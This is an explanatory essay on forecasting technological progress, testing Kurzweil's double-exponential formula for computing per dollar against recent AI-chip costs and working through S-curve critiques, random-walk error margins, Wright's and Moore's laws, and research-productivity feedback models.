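### The formula and its parts

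The formula that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century machines is:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

In the formula, (year − 1900)/100 is the number of centuries since 1900, so it equals 0 in 1900 and 1 in 2000. Raising 20.40/6.00, or 3.4, to that power and multiplying by 6.00 gives 6.00 in 1900 and 20.40 in 2000. Subtracting 11.00 gives the exponent of 10, which is −5 in 1900 and 9.4 in 2000.

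The yearly increase in this exponent of ten itself grows by about 1.2% a year, or 3.4-fold per century, so the curve is a double exponential. The doubling times in the table come from the formula's slope at each date.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5, or one every 28 hours | 4.1 |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion | 1.2 |
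| 2023 | about 10^16 | 0.91 |
| 2026 | about 10^17 | 0.88 |

Kurzweil derived this shape from a simple model. The power of computers, V, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build them, W. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V multiplied by N, the spending on computation. If N stays constant, W grows in proportion to itself, which is an ordinary exponential. If N grows exponentially, the percentage growth rate of W rises along with it, and the result is a double exponential. (The last line of algebra in Kurzweil's essay is a slip, since it simplifies to an exponent in t², but the equations themselves do lead to a double exponential.)

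The model gives a curve of the same shape as the fitted formula, but the magnitudes don't match. The model makes the growth rate proportional to spending on computation, and the fitted growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century. If the model were right, spending would have grown only 3.4-fold during the twentieth century, when computing went from a few tabulating machines to a worldwide industry. The formula describes the 49 data points, and the model adds little support for extending it beyond them.

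### The formula against real hardware

According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025, measured in 2025 dollars. Dividing these figures by 8 gives 8-bit operations per second, because an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as eight bit-operations. If Kurzweil's constant dollars are those of about 2000, his $1,000 is worth roughly $1,900 in 2025 dollars.

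| Calculations per second per $1,000 (2000 dollars) | Start of 2023 | Start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 1.1 × 10^16 | 1.1 × 10^17 |
| Average AI chip bought, 8-bit | 1.3 × 10^14 | 3.3 × 10^14 |
| Formula divided by hardware | about 80 | about 330 |

Over these three years the formula's value rises tenfold, while the hardware's improves 2.5-fold. Even the best chip, Google's TPU v6e at the price Google pays for it, reaches about 8.6 × 10^14, or about 1/130 of the formula's value for 2026. The hardware figures also overstate performance for the price, since they use peak speeds and leave out the cost of the rest of the server.

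The comparison depends on what the formula counts. For 2000 onward, Kurzweil assumed "neural net connection calculations", the simple operations that imitate signals passing between neurons. He expected these to be at least 100 times cheaper than calculations on an ordinary processor, which he equated with about six years of progress. The formula has no separate term for this switch, so the curve continues smoothly through 2000 even though the unit changes.

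The larger gaps in the table are the fairer result, because 8-bit arithmetic on an AI chip is already very close to the simple kind of calculation that Kurzweil had in mind. Dividing the later values by 100 to convert them to ordinary calculations would count the same reduction twice. It would lower them to about 10^14 for 2023 and 10^15 for 2026, so the hardware would match the formula in 2023 and fall short by a factor of about three in 2026.

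Kurzweil's own later data also show slower growth than the formula predicts. In his 2024 book, he wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. The formula predicts an increase of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, which is about 20 times larger.

Most of the error comes from the acceleration. The *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) found that MIPS per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years, a doubling time of 1.7 years, as AI Impacts reports. A plain exponential at that rate, starting from the formula's value for 2000, reaches about 10^14 in 2026, a third of what the average AI chip delivers. The estimate is this close partly by luck, since an 8-bit operation does less work than a processor instruction.

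### Three curves through the same points

In 2001 the data gave Kurzweil good reason to draw an accelerating curve. They could not tell him whether the acceleration would last, as an invented series illustrates. Suppose that an analyst has five measurements of the computing that $1,000 buys, taken over twenty years, and tries three curves:

- an exponential that doubles every two years, 2^(t/2);
- a double exponential, 10^(15 × (1.2^(t/20) − 1));
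- an S-curve that starts out doubling every two years but has a ceiling of 10,000.

| Year | Measured | Exponential | Double exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 30 | 32 | 27 | 32 |
| 15 | 170 | 181 | 158 | 178 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1,024 | 1,000 | 929 |
| 30 | | about 33,000 | about 52,000 | about 7,700 |
| 40 | | about 1 million | about 4 million | about 9,900 |
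| 60 | | about 1 billion | about 83 billion | about 10,000 |

All three curves come within 10% of every measurement, and prices and speeds for old computers are rarely known that accurately. The highest forecast is 400 times the lowest twenty years after the last measurement, and about 8 million times after forty years.

The S-curve falls further behind the exponential as it nears its ceiling. When it has reached a fraction p of the ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p). At 10% of the ceiling, the gap is only 11%. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, suggests that most people would accept a 15% gap as significant, which the curves reach at 13% of the ceiling. That threshold assumes clean data. If the points scatter by a factor of two, the gap matches the scatter only at 50% of the ceiling, when the S-curve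 can double only once more.

### A statistical test of six long series

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested whether progress in information technology has been exponential. They used a database by the engineers Koh and Magee. Its six series cover performance and performance per dollar for each of information storage, transmission and processing. The storage data run from punch cards to optical disks, and the processing data from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. Five of the six series start in the nineteenth century. Nagy and colleagues kept only the data points that set a new record, and dropped one computer from 2001 because its published figures were wrong.

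Nagy and colleagues then fitted a family of curves with an adjustable constant, λ. If λ is zero, the curve is an exponential and the doubling time never changes. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount each year. With λ at −0.1, for example, a doubling time of three years would fall to about 2.3 years a decade later. The errors in neighbouring points were correlated, and standard regression assumes they are independent, so the researchers adjusted for the correlation.

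λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so the simple exponential was rejected. But a doubling time that keeps shrinking by a fixed amount eventually reaches zero, when performance would be infinite. Growth of this kind must therefore break down at some point, and the estimated dates for that point had margins of error too wide to be useful.

Nagy and colleagues also fitted Kurzweil's double exponential and a two-piece exponential, which grows at one steady rate up to a certain year and at another afterwards. They compared the curves using a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with extra constants. The shrinking-doubling-time curve scored worse than the two-piece curve in five of the six series and better than the double exponential in four. The differences were too small to establish which curve was right.

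This leaves open the most important question for a forecaster, which is whether growth will keep speeding up. A double exponential implies that it will, while a two-piece exponential implies that it sped up once and may then continue at a steady rate. Nordhaus found a sharp break around the Second World War, which supports a two-piece curve for computing, although growth in his series also slowed down and sped up again later. The investor Steve Jurvetson warned Nagy and colleagues that choosing segments by eye lets an analyst support almost any conclusion, so they estimated the year of the break from the data. Even so, they caution that curves fitted to the past may not predict the future. Their database dates from 2006, so it covers almost none of the period since clock speeds stalled.

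### Modis's S-curves and Kurzweil's reply

Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, argues that all natural growth follows an S-curve and that an exponential is only its early part. He attributes Kurzweil's double exponential to dividing performance by price. Performance rises along one S-curve and price falls along another, and depending on the constants, their ratio can rise faster than an exponential for a while or more slowly than one. Modis would therefore fit the two curves separately before dividing. He also dismisses the high R² values on Kurzweil's charts. R² measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, and a steep line and a nearly flat one can be perfectly correlated.

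The objection to R² is sound, and growth must end somewhere, but the ceiling is much harder to find. Modis starts from the "knee", the point at which Kurzweil thinks an exponential becomes explosive. He explains that an exponential has no knee, because the apparent bend moves whenever someone rescales the chart. He still estimates where the knee would lie for world population, US oil production and transistor counts, and concludes that growth beyond it never exceeds a factor of 100. A limit that depends on such an arbitrary point is unconvincing. By Kurzweil's count, computing per dollar rose 11,200-fold between 2005 and 2023, so if the knee was in 2005, growth has already exceeded Modis's limit.

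The ceiling of a fitted S-curve can also change with the years of data used. Modis projected that world population would level off at 9 billion using twentieth-century figures, but obtained a ceiling of 1.75 trillion using figures at 50-year intervals since the time of Christ. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% to a temporary ceiling of 33% within ten years. About three-quarters of the world's people are now online, so growth either resumed after that pause or never paused.

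In a reply printed with *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Kurzweil wrote that he had already made the same point about S-curves. He said his law covers the price-performance and capacity of information technologies, not population or oil, and that a new paradigm takes over when an old one levels off. He wrote that calculations per second per dollar had shown no slowdown through 2008, and that his predicted sixth paradigm was already under way in stacked memory chips and image sensors. He estimated from the physics of computation that a further trillions-fold improvement was possible.

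Modis had anticipated part of this answer. He argues that a series of S-curves follows a larger S-curve, as when chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries and then ran out. He says the smaller curves become shorter as the larger one nears its ceiling. He applied this to Microsoft Windows, whose versions had begun to replace each other faster, and judged the technology to be 69–80% exhausted. Kurzweil called the idea irrelevant, but it directly affects his case, because he treats ever-quicker paradigm changes as evidence of acceleration, while Modis would read them as a sign that the larger curve is nearing its ceiling.

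Kurzweil and Modis both accept that computing has a limit, but they disagree about how far away it is. Kurzweil's limits are based on what matter and energy allow, so they don't show how soon engineers will reach them. Modis's curve fits cannot locate the limit while growth is still close to exponential. Growth since 2005 has been slower than Kurzweil's formula predicts, but it has not levelled off.

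### The chart of historical milestones

Kurzweil's 2005 book also plots milestones from history as a whole, such as the origin of life, the invention of agriculture and the printing press. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone occurred and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line that descends towards the present, so major events appear to come faster and faster. Kurzweil used the chart to support his forecast of a "Singularity" around 2045, a period of change too rapid for unaided humans to follow.

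Much of the data came from lists that Modis had collected for his own articles, and he considers them weak. Only Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" gave dates for the entire period. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer supplied a list without dates, and Modis added the dates himself. Another list was Modis's own guesses, and one came from a biology professor's class assignment. Kurzweil then added Modis's average of 13 of the lists as if it were a new list, and counted 15 independent sources.

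Even with perfect dates, the way people choose events can produce the straight line. The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) sets out the algebra. Suppose someone picks events from 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years ago, which are evenly spaced on a logarithmic timeline. The gaps between them are 90, 900 and 9,000 years, so each gap is nine-tenths of the age of the older event. Any even spacing on such a timeline makes the gap proportional to the age, and proportional quantities form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

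This would happen even if history had not accelerated, as long as people found recent events more important than distant ones. The post notes that someone in 1600 would have listed as many great events for the previous hundred years as people now list for the twentieth century, while a modern list might reduce those earlier events to the Reformation. The post also suggests that population growth explains part of the acceleration in historical times, because more people make more inventions, but it does not estimate how much.

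Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, defends the pattern but describes it as hyperbolic, not exponential as Kurzweil did. He converted each gap between milestones into a rate of milestones per year and found an almost perfect fit to 2.054 / (2029 − year), which rises to infinity in 2029. An independent list by the physicist Alexander Panov produced a similar curve that reaches infinity in 2027. Korotayev expects the rate of change to slow after that point.

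The close agreement between the two separate lists is weaker evidence than it may seem. On the hyperbola, each gap is about half of the time remaining until 2029, and evenly spaced choices on a logarithmic timeline would give nearly the same result. The final date would then fall close to when people compiled the lists, which both date from the early 2000s.

Kurzweil's chart also stopped about 30 years before the book appeared. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, Kevin Drum extended the line to the present and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend a line on two logarithmic axes, because a logarithmic scale of time before the present has no room for the future, and that the chart only showed that change had accelerated in the past. That is a fair answer to Drum, but the chart would not show even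 past acceleration if the choice of events created the pattern. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kevin Kelly adds that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity had arrived.

The chart of computing power avoids this problem because it has an ordinary time axis and each point is a measured quantity rather than a judgement of importance.

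In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) wrote that an exponential fit to his milestone data predicted five new milestones between 2009 and 2021, while an S-curve predicted the next one for about 2033. He reported that none of the five had appeared and took this as support for the S-curve.

In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet. It came ten years earlier than his S-curve had predicted and fourteen years later than the first date the exponential had predicted. For the new analysis, he kept only the milestones since humans tamed fire and added 25 that ChatGPT suggested, after checking and editing them. He dated the taming of fire to 700,000 years ago, compared with 325,000 in his earlier table. He now expects the next milestone around 2050.

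## Putting a margin of error on a projection

As the three invented curves showed, a close fit to past data does not guarantee a good forecast. Adding constants to a formula improves the fit but not necessarily the forecasts. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested several formulas, including one proposed by Nordhaus that makes cost depend on both time and past production. Nordhaus's formula fitted the historical costs well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that the researchers left it out of their main comparison.

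A better test is a hindcast, which forecasts past years using only the data available before them. In one example from the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's Law to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014, then forecast the counts up to 2018. All the actual counts fell within the forecast range. This is encouraging, but it covers only four years of a technology known for steady progress, and a wide enough range would have contained the counts even if the forecast was poor. Checking whether a 95% range contains the outcome 95% of the time requires many forecasts.

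### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, made thousands of them, using a very simple model of how costs change:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of a technology's inflation-adjusted cost. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in y, which is negative when the cost falls. The last term, n(t), is a random yearly shock with a standard deviation of K. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift.

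After a shock, a random walk gives a different forecast from a line fitted to the data. Suppose a cost usually falls by 10% a year, but a shortage raises it by 30% in one year. A forecaster using the fitted line expects the cost to return to the line the next year. In a random walk, the forecast starts from the new, higher cost and falls by 10% a year from there. Because shocks accumulate in a random walk, its forecasts become less certain the further ahead they reach.

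To forecast the cost τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the latest cost and extend the average change over the past m years. If the yearly shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error (in logarithms) is:

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from new shocks before the forecast date and would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The second term arises because the forecaster estimates the drift from m past changes, and the effect of any error in that yearly rate grows with each year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. K is also an estimate, so with few data points the errors follow Student's t-distribution, which has wider tails than the normal distribution.

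In practice the shocks are not independent. A year in which costs fall unusually fast tends to precede another, partly because many of the figures are yearly averages. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year, which changes the variance to:

K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)]

They estimated θ in two ways. Averaging the values for individual technologies gave 0.25, while choosing the value that best reproduced the size of the actual forecast errors gave 0.63. They used 0.63, which nearly doubles the variance for long forecasts from long records, making the standard deviation about 38% larger.

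### Testing the model on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including chemicals, electronics, energy sources, household goods and food. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one, they took every run of six consecutive years, calculated the drift and noise from its five yearly changes, and forecast the cost in every later year in the series. They limited the forecasts to 20 years ahead, which left 6,391 forecasts.

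These forecasts overlap heavily, so they carry much less information than 6,391 independent ones would. To allow for the overlap, Farmer and Lafond simulated many artificial datasets of the same shape and compared the real errors with the simulated ones. The US milk series, which covers 79 years, supplies about a fifth of the forecasts, but the results were similar when every technology got equal weight.

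The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts. With θ at zero, the predicted squared errors were about half the actual ones. Setting θ to 0.63 made the predicted distribution match the errors for different technologies and horizons. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match the average size of the errors, so that part of the agreement was expected. It is stronger evidence that this one value worked for almost all horizons from one to twenty years and also reproduced the shape of the distribution.

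At long horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast. The bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead, and few series were long enough to test it much beyond that. Errors shrank when Farmer and Lafond used more past data, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested in detail, so a forecaster should normally use the whole record instead of only the latest years.

### What the 13 excluded technologies imply

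The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped include crude oil, petrol, refined sugar, gas pipelines and nuclear power, whose cost rose by about 14% a year in their data. Excluding them makes sense for testing how well an established trend continues. But Farmer and Lafond chose which technologies to drop using each one's full history, which a forecaster partway through would not have had.

This matters most for a new technology, because nobody yet knows which group it will fall into. In this sample, one technology in five showed no significant improvement. The true share is probably higher, since a technology that never reached the market has no price series. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), which uses nearly the same data, warns of a strong sample bias because the series come from published examples of falling costs.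 For a new technology, the central forecast is therefore likely to be too optimistic and the range too narrow.

When a technology has no cost record, some researchers ask experts about its design instead of its future cost. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues had experts rate how complex each component was and how much it had to be customised, then used the cost records of technologies with similar ratings to set a range. When they checked the method against the histories of wind power and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the actual costs.

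The sample also contains few technologies that improved nearly as fast as computing. Only transistors, computer memory (DRAM), hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing improved faster than about 11% a year. The test therefore mostly covers slow technologies, and applying it to fast ones assumes that they follow the same kind of random process.

### Two ten-year forecasts

The margin of error can differ greatly between two fast-improving technologies, as transistors and DNA sequencing show. The cost of a transistor fell by an average of 0.50 a year in natural logarithms, or about 39%, with K at 0.24, so in a typical year it fell by between about 23% and 52%. The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster, by an average of 0.84 a year, or about 57%, but K was 0.83, so in a typical year it fell by between about 1% and 81%.

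For transistors, the record has 37 yearly changes. The calculation for ten years ahead is as follows:

1. The central forecast is a fall of 10 × 0.50 = 5.0 in logarithms. Since e^5.0 is 148, a transistor becomes about 150 times cheaper.
2. The horizon term is 10 + 10²/37 = 12.70.
3. With θ at 0.63, the expression in square brackets is −1.26 + 2.623 × 12.70 = 32.06. Dividing by 1 + 0.63², or 1.397, gives 22.95.
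4. The standard deviation of the error is 0.24 × √22.95 = 1.15.
5. A 95% range extends about two standard deviations, or 2.30, each way. Since e^2.30 is about 10, the range runs from a tenth of the central forecast to ten times as much.

The same steps for DNA sequencing, with 12 past changes, produce a far wider range.

| | Transistors | DNA sequencing |
|---|---|---|
| Drift per year (μ) | −0.50 | −0.84 |
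| Noise per year (K) | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Past yearly changes (m) | 37 | 12 |
| Central forecast after ten years | about 150 times cheaper | about 4,400 times cheaper |
| Horizon term, τ + τ²/m | 12.70 | 18.33 |
| After correcting for autocorrelation | 22.95 | 32.59 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 1.15 | 4.74 |
| Two standard deviations, as a factor | 10 | 13,000 |
| 95% range | 15 to 1,500 times cheaper | 3 times dearer to 58 million times cheaper |

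The correction for autocorrelation substantially changes the range for transistors, which would otherwise be about 27 to 820 times cheaper. Because DNA sequencing has only 12 past changes, Student's t-distribution would widen its range further, to between about 8 times more expensive and 150 million times cheaper.

The margin of error for DNA sequencing is wider mostly because its cost trend is noisier. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* shows the cost of a human genome falling by about 75% between January and October 2008, when a new generation of machines arrived. A fall like that raises the average rate of decline but makes that average a less reliable guide to the next ten years.

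Later prices support this. Sequencing a genome cost about $95 million in 2001, and twelve years at the average rate bring that to about $5,000 in 2013, after allowing for inflation. The central forecast for 2022 would then have been about $3, a fall of nearly 2,000-fold, but the actual figure was around $500, a tenfold fall. In October 2026, Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a sequencing system that it said would make a $60 genome possible, when the central forecast would have been about nine cents. Companies do not all count the same expenses, but no accounting difference could explain a gap of that size. Both results are well inside the 95% range, which is so wide that almost any price would have fallen within it.

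The choice of starting date adds to the problem, because a random-walk forecast begins at the latest cost. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), sequencing a genome cost just above $4,000 in mid-2015 and less than $1,500 by the end of the year. Two forecasts with the same drift, started those few months apart, would have differed by a factor of nearly three at every later date.

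### A measure that doubles every year

Claims about less familiar technologies often give a doubling time and nothing else. Kurzweil's statement that the resolution of brain scanning doubles every year is one of these. The noise is then unknown, but Farmer and Lafond found that faster technologies also tend to have noisier records. Across their 53 technologies, the relation was roughly:

K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of improvement

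Doubling every year is a rate of 0.693 in natural logarithms, so K is about 0.55. The central forecast after twenty years is an improvement of 2^20, or about a million-fold. The table shows the 95% range around that forecast for records of different lengths, again using two standard deviations and θ = 0.63.

| Past yearly changes | Low end after 20 years | High end after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12-fold | 90 billion-fold |
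| 20 | 90-fold | 12 billion-fold |
| 40 | 300-fold | 3.6 billion-fold |

With twenty past changes, the low end means doubling every 3.1 years and the high end means doubling about every seven months. Even with forty years of data, the two ends differ by a factor of about 12 million.

The estimate of K is rough. The relation between speed and noise depends heavily on the five fast technologies, and transistors are much steadier than this relation implies, with K at 0.24 instead of 0.40. If a yearly doubling were as steady as the transistor record, twenty past changes would give a range from about 17,000-fold to 64 million-fold. Someone who claims a narrow margin therefore needs to show the yearly data, because the doubling time alone cannot support it. Farmer and Lafond also tested only costs, so applying their formula to scanner resolution requires a further assumption.

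Computing since 2000 provides a check on these widths. Yearly doubling from the value that Kurzweil's formula gives for 2000 would have reached about 1.7 × 10^17 calculations per second per $1,000 by the start of 2026, roughly 500 times what the average AI chip delivered. With twenty past changes and K at 0.55, this error is slightly more than one standard deviation. With the noise of the transistor record, it is about two and a half standard deviations, outside the 95% range. A margin of error calculated this way in 2000 could therefore have included the actual result, but only if it also included outcomes tens of thousands of times higher or lower than the central forecast.

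### Moore's Law and Wright's law as forecasting rules

All these forecasts assume that costs fall with time. Under Wright's law, unit cost instead falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles. Theodore Wright proposed the law in 1936 after studying aircraft manufacturing. Lafond and colleagues estimated a fall of 23% per doubling for solar panels.

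The 2013 hindcast by Nagy and colleagues compared these two rules and several others on 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years. Wright's law produced the best forecasts overall, followed closely by Moore's Law, which did slightly worse over long horizons. A rule based on yearly production, which reflects economies of scale, did worst over short horizons. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

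These tests also gave Wright's law an advantage. It forecasts the cost in a given year from cumulative production in that year, and the hindcasts used the actual production figure. A real forecaster would have to forecast production as well, which adds an error that the tests leave out. Even with this advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's Law when Lafond and colleagues compared them on 51 technologies.

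The two rules are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows by a constant percentage each year, it doubles at regular intervals, so a fixed fall in cost per doubling is also a fixed fall per year. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and the transistor data illustrate it. The natural logarithm of cumulative production grew by 0.582 a year, and each unit of that growth lowered the logarithm of cost by 0.849. Multiplying the two gives a fall in the logarithm of cost of 0.494 a year, almost exactly the 0.498 that Lafond and colleagues measured directly.

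Their margins of error coincide for the same reason. For Wright's law without autocorrelation, the variance of the error is:

σ² × (τ + (total future growth in experience)² / (sum of squared past yearly growth))

In this formula, σ is the yearly noise left after accounting for production, and "experience" means the logarithm of cumulative production. If experience grows by the same amount r every year, the fraction becomes (τr)²/(mr²), which simplifies to τ²/m, as in the formula for Moore's Law. Wright's law can gain an advantage only when production grows unevenly, because the forecaster can then see how costs respond to faster and slower growth.

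Cumulative production seldom grows that unevenly, because adding up many years smooths out the good and bad ones. Lafond and colleagues calculated that if yearly production grows by about 10% a year on average, the growth of cumulative production fluctuates only about 22% as much as the growth of yearly production. As a result, Wright's law and Moore's Law gave nearly identical forecasts for solar panels. Assuming that production kept growing at its past rate, Wright's law implied a yearly fall of 0.1209 in the logarithm of cost, and Moore's Law implied 0.1213.

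Wright's law and Moore's Law make different predictions when production suddenly speeds up or slows down. If a government doubled its purchases of a new scanner, Wright's law would predict that the cost would fall faster, and Moore's Law would predict that it would fall at the same rate as before. The Second World War provided a large test, because military needs drove production up and then down again. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used it to separate the effect of experience from that of time. In one example, Ford's output of an armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, while the labour needed for each car kept falling. Across data that included more than 500 military products, experience and time each accounted for about half of the fall in costs. The effect of experience varied greatly between products,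 so the average is a weak guide to any single product.

### Errors that the formulas leave out

The ranges above assume that the future resembles the past, apart from random shocks of the usual size. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption for six energy technologies by comparing earlier forecasts with the costs observed in 2019. Forecasts based on Moore's and Wright's laws were closer to the actual costs than experts' forecasts were, and their ranges contained those costs more often. But nearly all the forecasts of both kinds underestimated progress. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because new policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. The slight overestimates in Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts therefore do not justify always adjusting a projection downwards.

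Experts also tended to give narrower ranges than the models for costs in 2030. For fast-moving technologies, they may do this because they know something the cost data doesn't show, such as that a new machine is about to go on sale, or because they are overconfident. A forecaster can tell which only by keeping a record of past expert ranges and checking how often the actual costs fell within them.

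The choice of model is another source of error. *The structure of technological learning* finds that cost projections for equipment that makes hydrogen from water can differ substantially even with the same percentage fall in cost per doubling. They depend on whether experience in one country or with one design also lowers costs elsewhere, and on whether the analyst treats the equipment and its installation separately. A margin calculated within one model does not include these differences, so a forecaster should repeat the calculation under each plausible assumption and report the full spread.

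## Finding the cause of a trend and judging whether it carries over

Forecasters who calculate a margin of error from past data assume that whatever drove the trend will keep driving it. They can check this only by finding the cause. They also need to know the cause to judge whether a trend in chips is evidence about brain scanners. Kurzweil attributed all his curves to the feedback described in his law of accelerating returns.

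### Kurzweil's feedback model

Kurzweil first wrote this idea as equations in his 2001 essay, and the appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book has a cleaner version. V is the computing power that a unit of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The basic model takes four steps:

1. Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = c₁W.
2. Engineers add to their knowledge at a rate proportional to the power of their computers: dW/dt = c₂V.
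3. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W.
4. Knowledge therefore grows by a constant percentage each year, W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), and computing power grows with it.

This is an ordinary exponential. To match the acceleration in his data, Kurzweil multiplied the pace of learning by spending on computation, which grows exponentially as N = c₃e^(c₄t):

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) × W

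Dividing both sides by W gives the growth rate of knowledge, c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which rises exponentially. Adding up that growth from the start to time t gives a double exponential:

W = W₀ × exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × (e^(c₄t) − 1)]

The 2001 essay starts from the same assumptions, but the slip in its algebra led to V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t). Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this is Ca times Cb raised to a constant times t². V's growth rate therefore rises by the same amount every year, whereas in a double exponential it rises by the same percentage. If the growth rate doubles between year 20 and year 40, by year 80 it will be four times its year-20 value under the printed formula and eight times under the correct one. The slip did not affect Kurzweil's forecasts, because he took those from the formula he had fitted to the 49 machines.

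The second step is the questionable one because it assumes that doubling engineers' knowledge, and hence the power of their tools, doubles the pace at which they learn more. Kurzweil called his assumptions conservative because he thought innovations multiply one another's effects. But engineers may also find the easy improvements first, in which case their progress would slow as their knowledge grew.

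### What happens when the feedback is weaker or stronger

A more general equation allows for both possibilities:

dW/dt = cW^φ

The exponent φ (phi) sets how strongly existing knowledge helps researchers find more. At φ = 1, twice the knowledge means twice the pace of discovery, as Kurzweil assumed. At φ = 0, existing knowledge makes no difference, and below zero it gets in the way. For any value except 1, the solution is:

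W = [W₀^(1−φ) + (1−φ)ct]^(1/(1−φ))

If φ is below 1, knowledge grows only as a power of time. At φ = 0.5 it eventually grows like t², and at φ = 0.8 like t⁵. If φ is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero in a finite time, and knowledge becomes infinite. Each case in the table starts at 1 unit of knowledge, with an initial growth rate that would double it in two years.

| φ | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
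|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 20 | 63 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 77 | about 760 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| 1.2 | about 370 | infinite since year 14.4 | |

Exponential growth from feedback alone therefore requires φ to be exactly 1. Kurzweil worked through the case where φ is above 1 and rejected it because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine with finite matter and energy. He suggested instead that dW/dt is proportional to W × ln W, by analogy with a network whose value to each user rises with the logarithm of its size. That equation produces a double exponential even without growth in spending. But he chose the ln W factor because it matched the acceleration in his data, and hardware since 2000 has fallen far behind the accelerating curve. He did not work through the case where φ is below 1 because he assumed the pace of discovery was at least proportional to knowledge.

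### The research effort behind Moore's Law

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured how much research it took to keep Moore's Law going. They added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then divided the total by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. The percentage growth that each researcher produced therefore fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8% a year.

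The size of the fall depends on whose research is counted. Weighting each firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents reduces the factor to 8, and a broader count raises it to 26. For Intel alone it is 347, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's spending term, which makes the growth rate proportional to N. If 18 times the research had brought 18 times the growth rate, transistor counts would have been doubling every forty days by 2014. Kurzweil's N stands for spending on computation rather than research, but any large increase in that spending raises the same difficulty.

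Bloom and colleagues also estimated how quickly returns diminish. In their model, research productivity falls by a fixed percentage, β, for each 1% improvement in the technology. Research productivity for chips fell by about 7% a year while transistor counts grew by about 35% a year in natural logarithms, so β is 7/35, or 0.2, and φ, which equals 1 − β, is 0.8. With a constant number of researchers, a two-year doubling time would have lengthened to almost five years after two decades.

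Steady exponential growth is still possible with φ below 1 if research effort also grows exponentially. The technology's growth rate then settles at the growth rate of effort divided by β. For chips, effort growing at 6.8% a year supports improvement of about 34% a year. If the industry had expanded its research half as fast, transistor counts would eventually have doubled only about every four years.

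A β of 0.2 is also unusually low. Bloom and colleagues put it at 3.4 for the US economy as a whole and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields. Each percentage point of growth in research effort supported about five points of improvement in chips, but less than a quarter of a point in corn yields. Using chips as the model for other fields therefore means starting from one of the most favourable cases on record.

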